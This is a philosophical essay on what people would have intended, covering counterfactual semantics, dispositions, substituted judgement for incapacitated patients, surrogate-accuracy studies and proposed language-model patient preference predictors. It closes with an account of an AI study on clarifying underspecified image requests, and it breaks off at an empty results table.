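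Ferrero's view that most intentions carry unspoken conditions could give the friend some support. Ferrero adds that an implicit sense that the action has to be advisable stands in for the conditions a person has not yet spelled out. Perhaps the theatre-goer's intention to see the play carried the condition "unless a quartet is playing". If so, it became moot when she read the poster, and it is puzzling that she walked in. She may have failed to connect the poster with her condition, as people do when they walk past the shop where they meant to buy milk. Her reaction on learning her mistake would be some evidence. She probably had the condition if she groans that she had meant to go to any quartet that was on, and probably didn't if she says it's a pity she didn't think of it.

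Ferrero also distinguishes a condition on what a person intends from the chance that she will change her mind. Someone who says she'll come unless she changes her mind comes close to withdrawing the intention, rather than stating a condition on it. In Bratman's would-change case, the woman would have to weigh the two evenings again and give up the play. It would be odd to include that possible change of mind in what she intended beforehand, because then anyone who changed her mind for a good reason would count as having intended the new course all along.

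Ludwig (2015), in *What are Conditional Intentions?*, describes a conditional intention as a commitment to a contingency plan. The condition bears on the person's interests, is still unsettled for her, and is something she can find out about without undue difficulty. Ferrero, in *Ludwig on Conditional Actions*, prefers to characterise conditional intentions by their form rather than by the person's reasons for acting. Their dispute makes little difference to the theatre-goer's case, because both treat a conditional intention as a commitment that she would already have.

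### What makes it true that she would have

If what she would have intended is not something she intends, we need another account of what makes it true that she would have intended it. Lewis proposed a general account of statements about what would have been the case, and *Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics for Counterfactuals* (Lewis 1981) introduces it with the example of a penny. If there is a penny in his pocket, it is true that he would find one if he looked. We can imagine a world in which he looks and the pocket is empty, but that world differs from ours more than it needs to, because we were asked to suppose only that he looks.

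Lewis orders possible worlds by how little they differ from the actual one. "If A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in all the closest worlds where A holds. (He has a more complicated version for cases where there are closer and closer worlds without end.) For the theatre-goer, A is her stopping at the poster to consider the quartet. In all the closest worlds where she does this, her love of quartets, her purse and her sister are as they actually are, and she decides on the concert. So she would have intended to go, and mostly ordinary facts about her make this true, as in Lewis's example of the penny and his pocket.

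Her brother is a harder case. He likes plays and quartets equally, and he never saw the poster. If he had considered the quartet, his choice would have depended on whether he thought first of the cellist or of the leading actor, and nothing about him or the evening makes either thought more likely to come first. So a world in which he chooses the concert is as close to ours as one in which he stays with the play.

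On Lewis's account, it is false that the brother would have intended to hear the quartet, because in one of the two closest worlds he doesn't. It is also false that he would not have intended to hear it, because in the other he does. These claims are consistent, since denying that he would have intended to hear the quartet leaves it possible that he might have. As Hannikainen reports, Lewis similarly denied that if the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian. He also denied that Bizet would not have been Italian.

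Robert Stalnaker's theory doesn't allow ties. Any ordering of worlds has a single closest world in which the brother considers the quartet, and there he either intends to hear it or doesn't, so one of the two statements must be true. This principle is known as conditional excluded middle. But neither the facts nor our use of words determines which ordering to adopt. One acceptable ordering breaks the tie in favour of the concert and another in favour of the play, so each statement is true on one and false on the other, and Stalnaker treats both statements as indeterminate.

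| If the brother had considered the quartet ... | Lewis | Stalnaker |
|---|---|---|
| he would have intended to hear it | False | Indeterminate |
| he would not have intended to hear it | False | Indeterminate |
| he would have intended to go to the concert or to the play | True | True |

The last row resembles Bratman's intention to take a cab or a bus, which wasn't an intention to take either one in particular. The two accounts differ more sharply on the statement "Either he would have intended to hear it, or he would not have." It is true for Stalnaker however the tie is broken, but false for Lewis because each half is false.

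This disagreement matters less than it seems to for someone who wants to act on the brother's behalf. Lewis points out that a counterfactual is true on his theory exactly when it is true on Stalnaker's no matter how ties are broken. So the same claims about what a person would have intended are definitely true on both theories, and the claim about the brother isn't one of them. His case doesn't require an exact tie, either. Other theorists allow worlds to differ from ours in ways we can't compare, much as the pleasures of a play and a concert may be hard to compare. Lewis shows that, if we consider only finitely many worlds, this doesn't change which counterfactuals are definitely true.

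The issue remains open. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, report that conditional excluded middle has recently become more popular. It suggests that there is a fact about how a coin that nobody flipped would have landed. The linguistic evidence for it is that "it's not true that he would have gone" sounds equivalent to "he wouldn't have gone", although on Lewis's account the first is weaker. Shaffer (2016), in *What if Bizet and Verdi Had Been Compatriots?*, thinks Stalnaker did not need to bring in vagueness about meaning, and that a purely epistemic explanation, based on what we are in a position to accept, is enough. Rieger recalls a more general doubt, prompted by pairs of conditionals like those about the composers, about whether any coherent theory of such conditionals is possible.

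### Who asks, when and with what information

Even for the theatre-goer, who has a clear preference, "if she had considered it" does not specify who or what would have brought the quartet to her attention, when, or what she would have been told about it.

| What prompts her | When | What she learns | What she would intend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend who plays the viola in the quartet | Last week, before she buys a ticket | They are playing Schubert | The concert |
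| The poster | 7.10, on her way in | A quartet is playing nearby | The concert, after five minutes' thought |
| Her sister, who has come to see the play with her | 7.25, in the foyer | The same | The play |
| A critic | That afternoon | The cellist is ill and a student is replacing him | The play |

In all four rows she considers the quartet, and her tastes are the same. In the foyer, she would be embarrassed to abandon her sister. The critic tells her something she would never have learned from the poster.

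Lewis expected answers to shift in this way. He says that context, and people's attitudes and understandings, make some facts count for more than others when we compare worlds, and that our linguistic practice leaves the ordering of worlds partly undetermined. In Lewis (1997), *Finkish Dispositions*, he mentions that we can narrow down the possibilities by supposing that something happens at a certain time while holding fixed the actual course of events before then. If we suppose that the theatre-goer considers the quartet at 7.10, she already has her ticket and has arranged her lift home, so we shouldn't imagine that she has kept the evening free.

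But this rule doesn't settle which time to choose. The viola player could think of last week and her sister could think of 7.25, and both could sincerely claim to know what the theatre-goer would have wanted. Philosophers who study dispositions meet a similar problem with words such as "poisonous", since a substance that is poisonous when swallowed may be harmless on the skin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a two-step approach, which first spells out the circumstances and the response that the word implies, and then analyses the disposition. Likewise, anyone who says that the theatre-goer would have wanted the concert should be ready to say when she would have wanted it and what she would have known.

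Someone acting on her behalf would naturally consider what she would want at the moment he has to act, with the information he could give her then, because that is the choice she would face if he could reach her. This is a sensible convention, but not a discovery about her, since nothing in her mind picks out that moment over the others.

### When considering a matter changes it

We might still try to define intention with a carefully specified conditional. On this definition, a person intends to do something if and only if she would intend to do it if she considered the question at that moment. The definition is attractive because it covers matters she has never considered, but considering a matter can change her mind about it or give her a view she didn't have.

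At 7.40 the theatre-goer is watching the play from a seat near a side door. She is comfortable, hasn't noticed the slight draught, and has no plans to change seats. If an usher asked whether she wanted to get out of the draught, she would feel it at once and decide to move in the interval. That conditional is already true at 7.40, so the definition implies that she already intends to move. But she would form the intention only in response to the usher's question. She hasn't looked for another seat, and if he doesn't ask, she will sit there happily until half past ten.

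The definition also fails in the opposite direction. At 7.40 she intends to stay to the end, and has told the restaurant to expect her at a quarter to eleven. Suppose that if anyone asked whether she really meant to stay, she would notice how tired she was and decide to leave at the interval. The conditional is then false, although she intends to stay. Similarly, on her way in she intended to see the play, but would have changed her mind if she had spent five minutes at the poster.

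Robert Shope named this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978). Someone commits it when they analyse a statement by means of a conditional and overlook the possibility that the statement might change from true to false if the condition came about.

C. B. Martin used the same idea against a simple account of dispositions, on which a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. His main example is an "electro-fink", a machine that instantly makes a wire live when a conductor touches it. Until then the wire is dead, even though current would flow if a conductor touched it. On a reverse cycle, the machine makes a live wire go dead as soon as something touches it. Lewis, who accepts the refutation, calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as it was put to the test, and says that the lack of a disposition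 can be finkish too. At 7.40 the theatre-goer's intention to stay is like the live wire on the reverse cycle, and her lack of any intention to move is like the dead wire.

Lewis considers the objection that if a test doesn't destroy a disposition instantly, the thing being tested still has the disposition for a moment, and so may respond after all. He answers that some responses take time and can be interrupted, as when a circuit breaker cuts off a current before it kills anyone. The theatre-goer likewise takes time to reconsider, so if someone asks what she is doing this evening, she can report her intention first and will say she is seeing the play. If someone asks what would be the best way to spend the evening, she may end up at the concert. A helper who wants to know what she already intends should ask the question she can answer without deliberating, though even a prompt answer can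 be a new decision, as it was with the neighbour's ladder.

Lewis fixes this by looking for the property that underlies a disposition. A fragile glass has some property that, together with a blow, would cause it to break. Suppose a sorcerer plans to cast a spell on the glass the moment anyone strikes it, so that it loses this property and survives. The glass is still fragile now, because it would break if someone struck it and it kept the property. We can treat the theatre-goer the same way. She would stay if someone asked her whether to stay and her present state of mind didn't change.

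This gives the right result for her intention to stay, but it doesn't yet distinguish intentions from other dispositions. The neighbour's good nature would also lead him to say yes if asked, and would still be there afterwards, but it isn't an intention to lend his ladder. The conditional can be true whether or not the underlying state is already guiding what the person does.

Some philosophers think the repair fails even for glasses. *Lewis’ Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised* (2018) grants that it deals with finks but not with "masks", which leave a disposition in place and block its effect. People often mask their intentions. For example, if a shy guest intends to leave at ten and her host asks whether she has to go early, she would mislead him by saying no, while still intending to leave at ten.

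The sorcerer's spell comes from outside the glass, so it is easy to say that the glass itself is fragile. But the guest's shyness and the theatre-goer's tiredness belong to them, so one might argue that they were never really disposed to do what they would not have done when asked. Randolph Clarke's *Opposing Powers* (2010) argues that a mask can be internal to the thing whose disposition it masks. Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird (2007), however, deny that we can answer Kripke's sceptic by supposing that people have straightforward dispositions to follow a rule, masked by their own contrary dispositions. Their view would trouble anyone who wanted to reduce intentions to dispositions. It is less of a problem if we can point to an effect the intention has already had, such as the theatre-goer's booking a table for a quarter to eleven.

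### The adviser who knows everything

We can keep adding to what the theatre-goer would have known until she knows everything relevant and reasons about it without mistakes. Peter Railton built a well-known theory on this kind of supposition in *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*, both from 1986. He describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him feel worse. Clear fluids would be better for him.

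Railton imagines a second version of Lonnie, Lonnie-Plus, who has full information about Lonnie's body, character, history and circumstances, as well as perfect powers of reasoning and imagination. If Lonnie-Plus were about to find himself in Lonnie's place, he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, because Lonnie is dehydrated. On Railton's view, this is what it is for clear fluids to be good for Lonnie.

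Railton deliberately made Lonnie-Plus an adviser to Lonnie, rather than asking what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself. Lonnie would benefit from seeing a doctor to find out what is wrong with him, but Lonnie-Plus already knows and needs no diagnosis. If we defined Lonnie's good by what a fully informed Lonnie would want for himself, we would commit the conditional fallacy. Making Lonnie-Plus an adviser avoids this, because he can want Lonnie to see a doctor even though he doesn't need one himself.

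David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that anyone could have the information that such an adviser needs. To compare whole lives, she would have to know what each is like from the inside. If she lived through them one after another, then after a career as a musician in a big city she couldn't experience the life of an Amish woman as it is for someone who knows of no alternative. If she instead forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all her memories at the end, she would remember many outlooks with different values, and it is unclear what would justify using any one of them to rank the others.

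Connie Rosati raises a related worry in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). To appreciate so many different lives, the adviser might need a very different personality from the person she is advising, who could fairly ask why this stranger's wishes should matter to her. Knowing more than the theatre-goer doesn't by itself make the adviser the right person to ask, since after living a thousand lives she might find both plays and quartets tedious and want the theatre-goer to go home to bed.

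These objections are strongest when the adviser has to rank whole lives. The adviser needs to know some physiology and how Lonnie feels to advise him about his drink. Advising the theatre-goer requires knowing the two programmes, how tired she is and how much she usually enjoys such evenings. Someone could know all that and still be recognisably like the theatre-goer. So a modest version of Railton's theory may work for small choices even if Sobel and Rosati are right about large ones.

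But Railton's theory is about what is good for a person, not what the person intends. Lonnie intends to drink milk. If he asks a companion for milk and she gives him water, she may be doing him good, but she isn't doing what he asked. His wish to feel better is an excellent reason for her to tell him that he is dehydrated and that water will help, but he has still asked for milk. Similarly, the hotel clerk should have told Bratman that the seven o'clock bus would make him miss his plane.

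### What a counterfactual want can justify

The friend who swapped the theatre-goer's ticket was right about what she would have wanted, and that gave him a good reason to tell her about the quartet. A message would have taken almost no effort, and she could have ignored it or changed her mind. If he knew about the concert all week and said nothing, she could fairly complain that he might have told her, even though he did nothing contrary to her intentions.

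Suppose she had instead asked him to get her a ticket for something in town that evening and left the choice to him. Then her love of quartets properly guides him in carrying out her intention. To justify choosing the concert, he only needs to claim that it was one of the options she left open and that she would have preferred it to the others, not that she intended to hear this quartet.

The friend has less to go on with the brother, because neither evening is definitely the one the brother would have chosen. If the brother would be equally content with both, the friend can pick one. But a tie doesn't always mean indifference. Someone might be torn between two evenings and care very much about making the choice himself, and then the friend should leave it to him if he can.

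Sometimes people have to decide for someone they can't ask, as when a family chooses treatment for a patient who can't speak. What she would have wanted may then be their best guide. Following it respects her tastes and values and may well do her good, but she hasn't authorised the choice as she would have by making it herself. The friend with the tickets had no such excuse, because he could have rung the theatre-goer. Even if she loves the concert and thanks him for it, she can still truthfully tell him that she had meant to see the play.

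## A patient who cannot be asked: decisions made on what someone would have chosen

The friend with the tickets could have rung the theatre-goer, but a son whose mother has had a severe stroke may be unable to ask her what she wants. When a patient can't make a medical decision, a surrogate, usually a relative, makes it for her. *Clarifying substituted judgement* (Phillips and Wendler, 2014) cites a study in which 47 per cent of hospital patients over 65 needed a surrogate within two days of admission.

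Many American courts and clinicians expect surrogates to use substituted judgement, which means making the decision the patient would have made if she were competent (able to understand her options and choose between them). *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into a counterfactual question about what she would have decided and a moral claim that the surrogate ought to decide the same way. Someone can think the question has an answer and still reject the claim. English judges, for example, must consider a patient's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, but *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and Best Interests* quotes a ruling that they must decide on his best interests, not on what he would have decided.

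The substituted judgement standard was originally about money. As Phillips and Wendler recount, English courts in the early nineteenth century could spend an incompetent person's property only for that person's own benefit. They couldn't give anything to a relative in need, even when the owner would clearly have wanted to. The new standard allowed such gifts, and American courts later applied it to medical decisions.

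### An instruction, a way of life, or neither

Suppose a retired surveyor has a stroke and can no longer understand what anyone says to her. Her kidneys then fail, and the doctors ask her son whether to start dialysis, which would keep her attached to a machine for several hours three times a week.

She might have watched her brother go through dialysis and signed a statement refusing it if she ever lost the ability to decide. She has then considered the matter and settled it in an advance directive, which on the usual view takes priority over any guess about what she would have chosen. But if the doctors propose two weeks of dialysis while her kidneys recover, her son may wonder whether she meant to refuse that too. Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, points out that we can normally ask a competent person what her instruction meant, but by the time a directive applies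 it is too late to ask.

Or she may have left no directive and never thought about dialysis. Perhaps, after nursing her mother, she resolved that nobody was to prolong her life once she could no longer recognise her children. If she no longer recognises her son, that resolution covers dialysis, just as a policy of drinking one glass of wine covers a supper she didn't foresee. Or perhaps she just valued her independence. She lived alone at eighty, refused a stairlift and walked to the shops in the snow. That counts against making her depend on a machine, but she had also accepted a pacemaker without complaint, and she had decided nothing about this kind of treatment.

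Surrogates turn to substituted judgement for people like her. *An Ethical Façade?* mentions Earle Spring, who had not clearly expressed wishes for or against treatment while he was competent. His family believed he would have chosen to stop treatment, and the court applied substituted judgement in his case.

Joseph Saikewicz had never been able to give an instruction or adopt his own way of life. He was 67 when doctors diagnosed leukaemia in April 1976, and he had lived in state institutions in Massachusetts since 1923. He had a mental age of under three and communicated by gestures and grunts. Chemotherapy offered him a 30 to 40 per cent chance of remission, probably for between two and thirteen months, but it could not cure him and would make him very ill. Without it he would probably die within weeks or months, with little pain. Most people able to choose accept chemotherapy in this situation.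 A probate judge nevertheless ordered that Saikewicz should not have it, and the state's highest court upheld the order that July. He died in September.

Liacos (1977) later gave the court's reasons in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*. He wrote that most patients' choices had no direct bearing on what Saikewicz would have chosen, because most patients know why they are suffering and can hope for something from it. For a fair comparison, we would have to tell people only that something unfamiliar and painful was going to happen to them, in strange surroundings where someone might tie them down, and that they could not understand its benefits. Then we could ask how many would agree.

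Liacos concluded that the decision should be the one Saikewicz would have made if he were competent but took his own "present and future incompetency" into account. So we have to imagine a Saikewicz who understands leukaemia and also knows that he will not understand the treatment while receiving it.

It is hard to say who a competent Saikewicz would have been. He would probably not have spent fifty years in institutions, and he might have had a trade, a religion and firm opinions about doctors. The woman who never thought about baptism at least had a character and a history from which her friends could guess her answer. The real Saikewicz had habits and fears, and they mattered a great deal, but we can't infer from them how he would have weighed three months of life against three weeks of sickness.

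The court's evidence was that chemotherapy would frighten and confuse Saikewicz, and that staff might have to restrain him. These are excellent reasons against treatment, but they concern his interests, and his court-appointed guardian had recommended against treatment because he thought that was in Saikewicz's best interests. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* notes that the best-interests standard, unlike substituted judgement, doesn't require the person ever to have been competent. Liacos wanted to give Saikewicz the same right to refuse treatment as anyone else and to avoid imposing the majority's choice on him. A court can do both without claiming to know what he would have decided.

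### Which version of the patient decides

Even for someone with eighty years of opinions, like the surveyor, the standard leaves much unspecified. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, argue that the standard in its usual form is "indeterminate in content". A surrogate has to imagine the patient as competent, but the standard doesn't specify how competent, or what else to imagine about her outlook and circumstances.

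Broström lists several ways to specify what a patient would have decided. The son could ask what his mother would have decided when she was last competent, which was in the ambulance, when she was terrified and would have agreed to anything. He could ask what she would have decided at the height of her powers, at 45, when she scorned invalids and would have refused. He could also ask what she would characteristically have decided, or what she would have decided under favourable conditions. If a kidney nurse had spent an hour explaining dialysis to her, she might have agreed to try it for a month.

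The friend with the theatre tickets could go by what the theatre-goer would want at the moment the friend had to act. The son can't do the same, because when he has to act, his mother can't take in what he tells her. He has to imagine her changed in some way that would let her answer, and different changes lead to different answers.

A related objection is that if she were competent, she wouldn't have had the stroke, so her decision would concern a healthier woman. Broström thinks a few clarifications can deal with this, and the court's wording in the Saikewicz case is one attempt. The surrogate imagines her lucid for long enough to decide about her actual condition. But this doesn't settle whether she is frightened, how much she has learned about dialysis, or whether she is thinking as she did at 45 or at 80.

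Which of these to choose should depend on why we care what she would have decided. Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is Hypothetical Consent a Substitute for Actual Consent?*, doubt the usual answer, which is that substituted judgement extends her self-determination. We have reason to respect a competent person's refusal of dialysis because she usually knows her own interests best, choosing freely may be valuable in itself, and she is responsible for what she chooses. None of these reasons obviously applies when her son works out a choice she never made, because he is relying on his own judgement of her rather than on a judgement she made.

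### Deciding by her values instead

Phillips and Wendler accept that a surrogate can't give a patient back control over her treatment, but they think he can still respect her autonomy by choosing whatever best promotes the life she valued for herself. On their "endorsed life" interpretation, asking what she would have chosen is a useful rule of thumb, because people usually choose in line with their values. If she would have chosen against her values, the surrogate should follow her values.

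One example is a patient who always avoided needles and now needs antibiotics through a drip. If she were competent she would refuse, so on a literal reading of substituted judgement the surrogate should refuse too. But it matters why she avoided needles. If her religion taught that injections violate something sacred, the surrogate has a strong reason to decline them. If she had a phobia that she regretted and could never overcome, the surrogate would not help her by giving in to it on her behalf.

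This seems right, and an advantage is that it bases the decision on something that was true of her. Whether she regretted her fear is a fact about her life, which a sister or an old friend may know. The approach also allows that some questions have no single correct answer. As Phillips and Wendler say, we don't honour an unconscious man by working out which socks he would have picked. If two treatments fit his values equally well, his surrogate may choose either.

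Values can conflict, though. The surveyor valued her independence, but she also wanted to see her granddaughter grow up, and she never had to choose between them. Phillips and Wendler could say that either decision about dialysis is then consistent with the life she endorsed. But if she would have cared a great deal which decision her son made, dialysis would be an unformed detail, and he might reasonably want to know how she would have ranked the two values. He would then be asking again what she would have decided, and under what conditions.

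The philosopher Daniel Brudney has proposed authenticity as the basis for deciding according to what a patient would have chosen. As Phillips and Wendler explain his view, following that choice continues the life she led and keeps it coherent. He gives it less weight than an actual choice, so the patient's best interests or her family's needs may sometimes outweigh it. Phillips and Wendler object that not everything in a person's life is worth continuing. They imagine a man who loved his family, but who became angry whenever he had to make medical decisions, ignored their interests, and apologised afterwards. They think it would be perverse for his surrogate to ignore the family's interests for the sake of continuity.

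Brudney's more recent work may answer this objection. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) reports that he now measures authenticity along four axes: how well the patient's values fit together at one time, how well they fit together over the years, how far she affirmed them on reflection, and how committed she was to them. The angry man's decisions would score badly, since he regretted them. Brudney compares two Jehovah's Witnesses who would both refuse a blood transfusion. One has been devout for decades, while the other converted recently, isn't especially devout, and has belonged to several faiths. Brudney thinks that what the patient would have chosen nearly settles the first case but may carry little weight in the second.

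His comparison fits what we would say about the two men's intentions. The devout man has probably organised much of his life around refusing blood, so he may well have a standing intention that covers a transfusion he never foresaw. The recent convert might refuse if someone asked him today, but that could be a new decision. A surrogate who refuses for each man because "he would have said no" overlooks this difference.

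### How often surrogates predict correctly

However we complete the standard, a surrogate has to know the patient well to meet it. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise a systematic review they published the year before. It covered 16 studies, in which researchers put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and collected 19,526 paired answers.

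More than nine in ten scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive. In one, patients imagined that a major stroke had left them in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine, and that after a few months their doctor thought they were unlikely to wake. The researchers asked them what they would have told the doctor to do if their heart stopped. Each surrogate, questioned separately, had to predict the patient's answer.

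Surrogates correctly predicted what patients would want about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than the next of kin the law would have appointed. Discussing the patient's preferences beforehand didn't improve accuracy, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a similar median of 71 per cent. The middle half of the results lay between 64 and 75 per cent, and the full range was 33 to 100. Some of the studies it lists suggest that discussion helps. In one from 1994, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* describes another review, which found that accuracy improved when researchers specifically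 told relatives to use substituted judgement. Perhaps without that instruction some relatives say what they think would be best for the patient.

These percentages can overstate how well surrogates know a patient's wishes when nearly everyone wants the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 pairs who considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke.

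| | Patient wants the drug | Patient refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts yes | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicts no | 4 | 1 |

The patients and their surrogates agreed in 192 of the 200 pairs, or 96 per cent. But 195 of the patients said yes, and so did 195 of the surrogates, so pairing them at random would produce agreement in about 95.1 per cent of pairs (0.975² + 0.025²). The kappa statistic corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.96 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. Of the five patients who didn't want the clot-dissolving drug, only one had a surrogate who knew it. When the question was about joining one type of drug trial, kappa was −0.02.

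### An answer given when asked

A patient in a waiting room who has never thought about resuscitation might read the question about the coma, consider it for ten seconds and tick "no". Her husband, next door, might correctly predict that answer. But she may have formed her view only as she read the question, much as the neighbour would decide about his ladder only when asked.

So even a perfect score would not show that surrogates know what patients already intend. To show that, researchers would need some sign that a patient had settled the matter earlier. She might have raised it with her doctor, or stopped going to a hospital that she thought would resuscitate her against her will.

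It is also doubtful whether the studies test substituted judgement. Broström and Johansson argue that researchers have confused preferences about hypothetical situations with hypothetical preferences. The woman in the waiting room has a real preference about an imaginary coma, at least once she has ticked the box. A hypothetical preference is one she would have under other conditions, and nobody can observe it. Broström and Johansson think that under those conditions she should know the relevant facts, have thought the matter through, and not be under undue pressure from others. Her husband might be better at predicting what she would decide under those conditions than what she ticks after ten seconds.

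Invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose every patient has a considered view, and quick answers match it 85 per cent of the time. A husband who knew his wife's considered view perfectly would then score only 85 per cent on average when predicting her quick answers. According to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, people often change their minds about life-sustaining treatment, and they are more likely to do so if they haven't put their wishes in a directive. People without a directive are also the ones who most often need a surrogate to guess their wishes.

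This is a fair criticism of the studies, but it offers little reassurance about surrogates. Broström claims only that surrogates might be good at identifying considered decisions, since no one has shown otherwise. If a husband can't predict what his wife will say this afternoon, we would want evidence before trusting him to predict what she would say after long reflection.

### Predicting the answer by computer

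Since surrogates so often guess wrong, a statistical rule might do as well. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a very simple one, based on surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that she will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise that she doesn't. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and surrogates in 78.4 per cent. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that these scenarios were easier than most, which would explain why the surrogates did better than their usual 68 per cent.

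The rule takes no account of who the patient is. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a fuller proposal, the Patient Preference Predictor, which Annette Rid and David Wendler set out in 2014. They would survey large numbers of people about their treatment preferences and link the answers to characteristics such as age, education and religion. A hospital could then use the answers of people like the patient to estimate what she would want.

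Some philosophers object that a correct prediction isn't enough. If the surveyor's son refuses dialysis for her because most educated women of eighty refuse it, he has not acted on her reasons, even if she would have refused too. Liacos similarly wrote that individual choice is not determined "by the vote of the majority". He did allow such figures as evidence, which seems right, since other women's choices may help the son guess what his mother would have chosen, even though they don't make the guess true.

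Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, want to meet this objection by using data about the individual patient. They would take a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, and train it further on material by or about her, such as emails, social media posts, health records, and her answers to questionnaires about treatment. The result, which they call a P4, is supposed to predict which treatment she would want and estimate how sure she would be and how involved she would want her family to be.

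Their example is S, a woman of 26 whose heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her through a tube. A predictor based on surveys might indicate that most young women like her would not want this, while a P4 trained on her own writing might indicate that she would.

When Earp and colleagues published the proposal in January 2024, they knew of no such system that anyone had built or tested. Apart from a few informal experiments of their own on medical preferences, they relied on work in other areas. A model trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings had given answers to new questions that were convincingly similar to his. Other models had predicted people's film ratings, or their answers to one survey from their answers to others. Earp and colleagues admit that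 it is "no small leap" from film ratings to decisions about life and death. Their evidence that a computer could match or beat relatives at predicting patients' medical choices comes from predictors based on population data, including the simple rule from 2007.

They also consider the objection that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons, and reply that we don't require relatives to appreciate them either. If a daughter remembers from a recent conversation that her mother would refuse a treatment, doctors will take her word for it, even if she never understood why. But the daughter is reporting what her mother said about the treatment. A P4 would matter most when the patient had said nothing about the treatment, and then the model would be extrapolating from what she said about other things.

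Another objection, from Jakob Mainz, is that people may care how others work out their preferences. Someone might be content for her husband to guess but hate the idea of a computer going through her old posts. Earp and colleagues would let people decline a P4 or restrict the data it uses. They also worry that language models sound equally confident whether or not their answers are well supported, and they suggest that a P4's predictions should come with a measure of their uncertainty.

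Their plan does not solve the problem of incomplete conditions. S may have written one thing at nineteen and another last month. Earp and colleagues mention that engineers can give some material more weight by running the model through it more often, and that a patient could ask them to leave out posts more than ten years old. Each such choice affects which version of S the model imitates. Checking the predictions would also be difficult. Earp and colleagues concede that the closest possible test is to compare them with answers that patients gave to hypothetical scenarios while still competent. A P4 that passed this test would have predicted only what people say when asked, which is also all that successful surrogates have done in the accuracy studies.

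The proposal remains controversial. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that digital twins of this kind do not respect a patient's autonomy. The title of a 2026 article, *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, states a dilemma that could arise in S's case. The model could be unnecessary if she had written at length about tube feeding, because her family could read what she wrote, and unhelpful if she had written only about work and holidays, because it might have too little to go on. A defender could answer that some people leave thousands of pages that bear on the question indirectly, more than a grieving family could read in time.

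*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 surrogates who had made these decisions, 21 of whom supported the idea of a predictor. They tended to think, however, that surrogates should decide how to use the prediction, and some worried that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care. The other five said they would not use a predictor, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

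## An image request with details removed: what AI experiments assume about a user's intent

To test whether a husband can predict his wife's choice, researchers need her answer to compare with his. Researchers who build AI assistants also need an answer to compare against when they test whether an assistant can find out what a request leaves unsaid. One solution is to fix in advance everything the user wants and show the assistant only part of it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) does this with requests for pictures.

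M R and colleagues start from the fact that some questions help more than others. If someone asks for an image of a family having breakfast, the assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table should be. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably better. The researchers define the value of a question as the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect now.

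Suppose the user is equally likely to want an oak table or a white one. A picture with the right table is worth 10 to her and one with the wrong table is worth 2. An assistant that guesses can expect 6, while one that asks can get 10, so the question is worth 4. If the wrong food would lower the picture's value only from 10 to 9, asking about the food is worth half a point. (These numbers are invented.)

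In this calculation, the user's answer changes what the assistant knows but not how much she values each picture. That is reasonable if she already has a table in mind. If she has never thought about the table, the question may give her a preference she didn't have, as the usher's question about the draught would have done for the theatre-goer.

### Hiding eight details of a road sign

M R and colleagues took long captions that people had written for photographs. A language model split each caption into details and wrote a yes-or-no check for each one, such as whether the background is a blue sky. The researchers kept the 479 captions that yielded at least twenty details and set 78 of them aside for testing. They hid one to fifteen details from each caption, and a language model rewrote the rest as a short request.

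One of the captions describes a yellow warning sign on a pole. The request mentions the sign, the pole and two birds sitting on a light pole, but omits eight details, including the horse and buggy on the sign, the blue sky, a tree, and the fact that the birds are sitting apart. The assistant, a small language model called Qwen3-8B, can ask about the picture, and another model plays the user. This simulated user has the whole caption but is told to answer only what the assistant asks. The assistant then writes a full description of the picture, and a third model checks it for the eight details. M R and colleagues call the fraction of those details that appear recovered utility, so a description with six of the eight scores 0.75.

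In training, the assistant attempted each request 32 times, and the training reinforced what it did in attempts that scored above the average for that request. One version of the assistant practised with a patient user who answered as many questions as there were hidden details, and the other with a user who might stop early. If there are k hidden details, the chance that the second user answers at most b questions is (b/k)^1.5. With eight hidden details, the chance of four or fewer answers is about 35 per cent.

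The table gives the percentage of hidden details that each version recovered on the test captions.

| Assistant | Without asking | One question per hidden detail, patient user |
|---|---|---|
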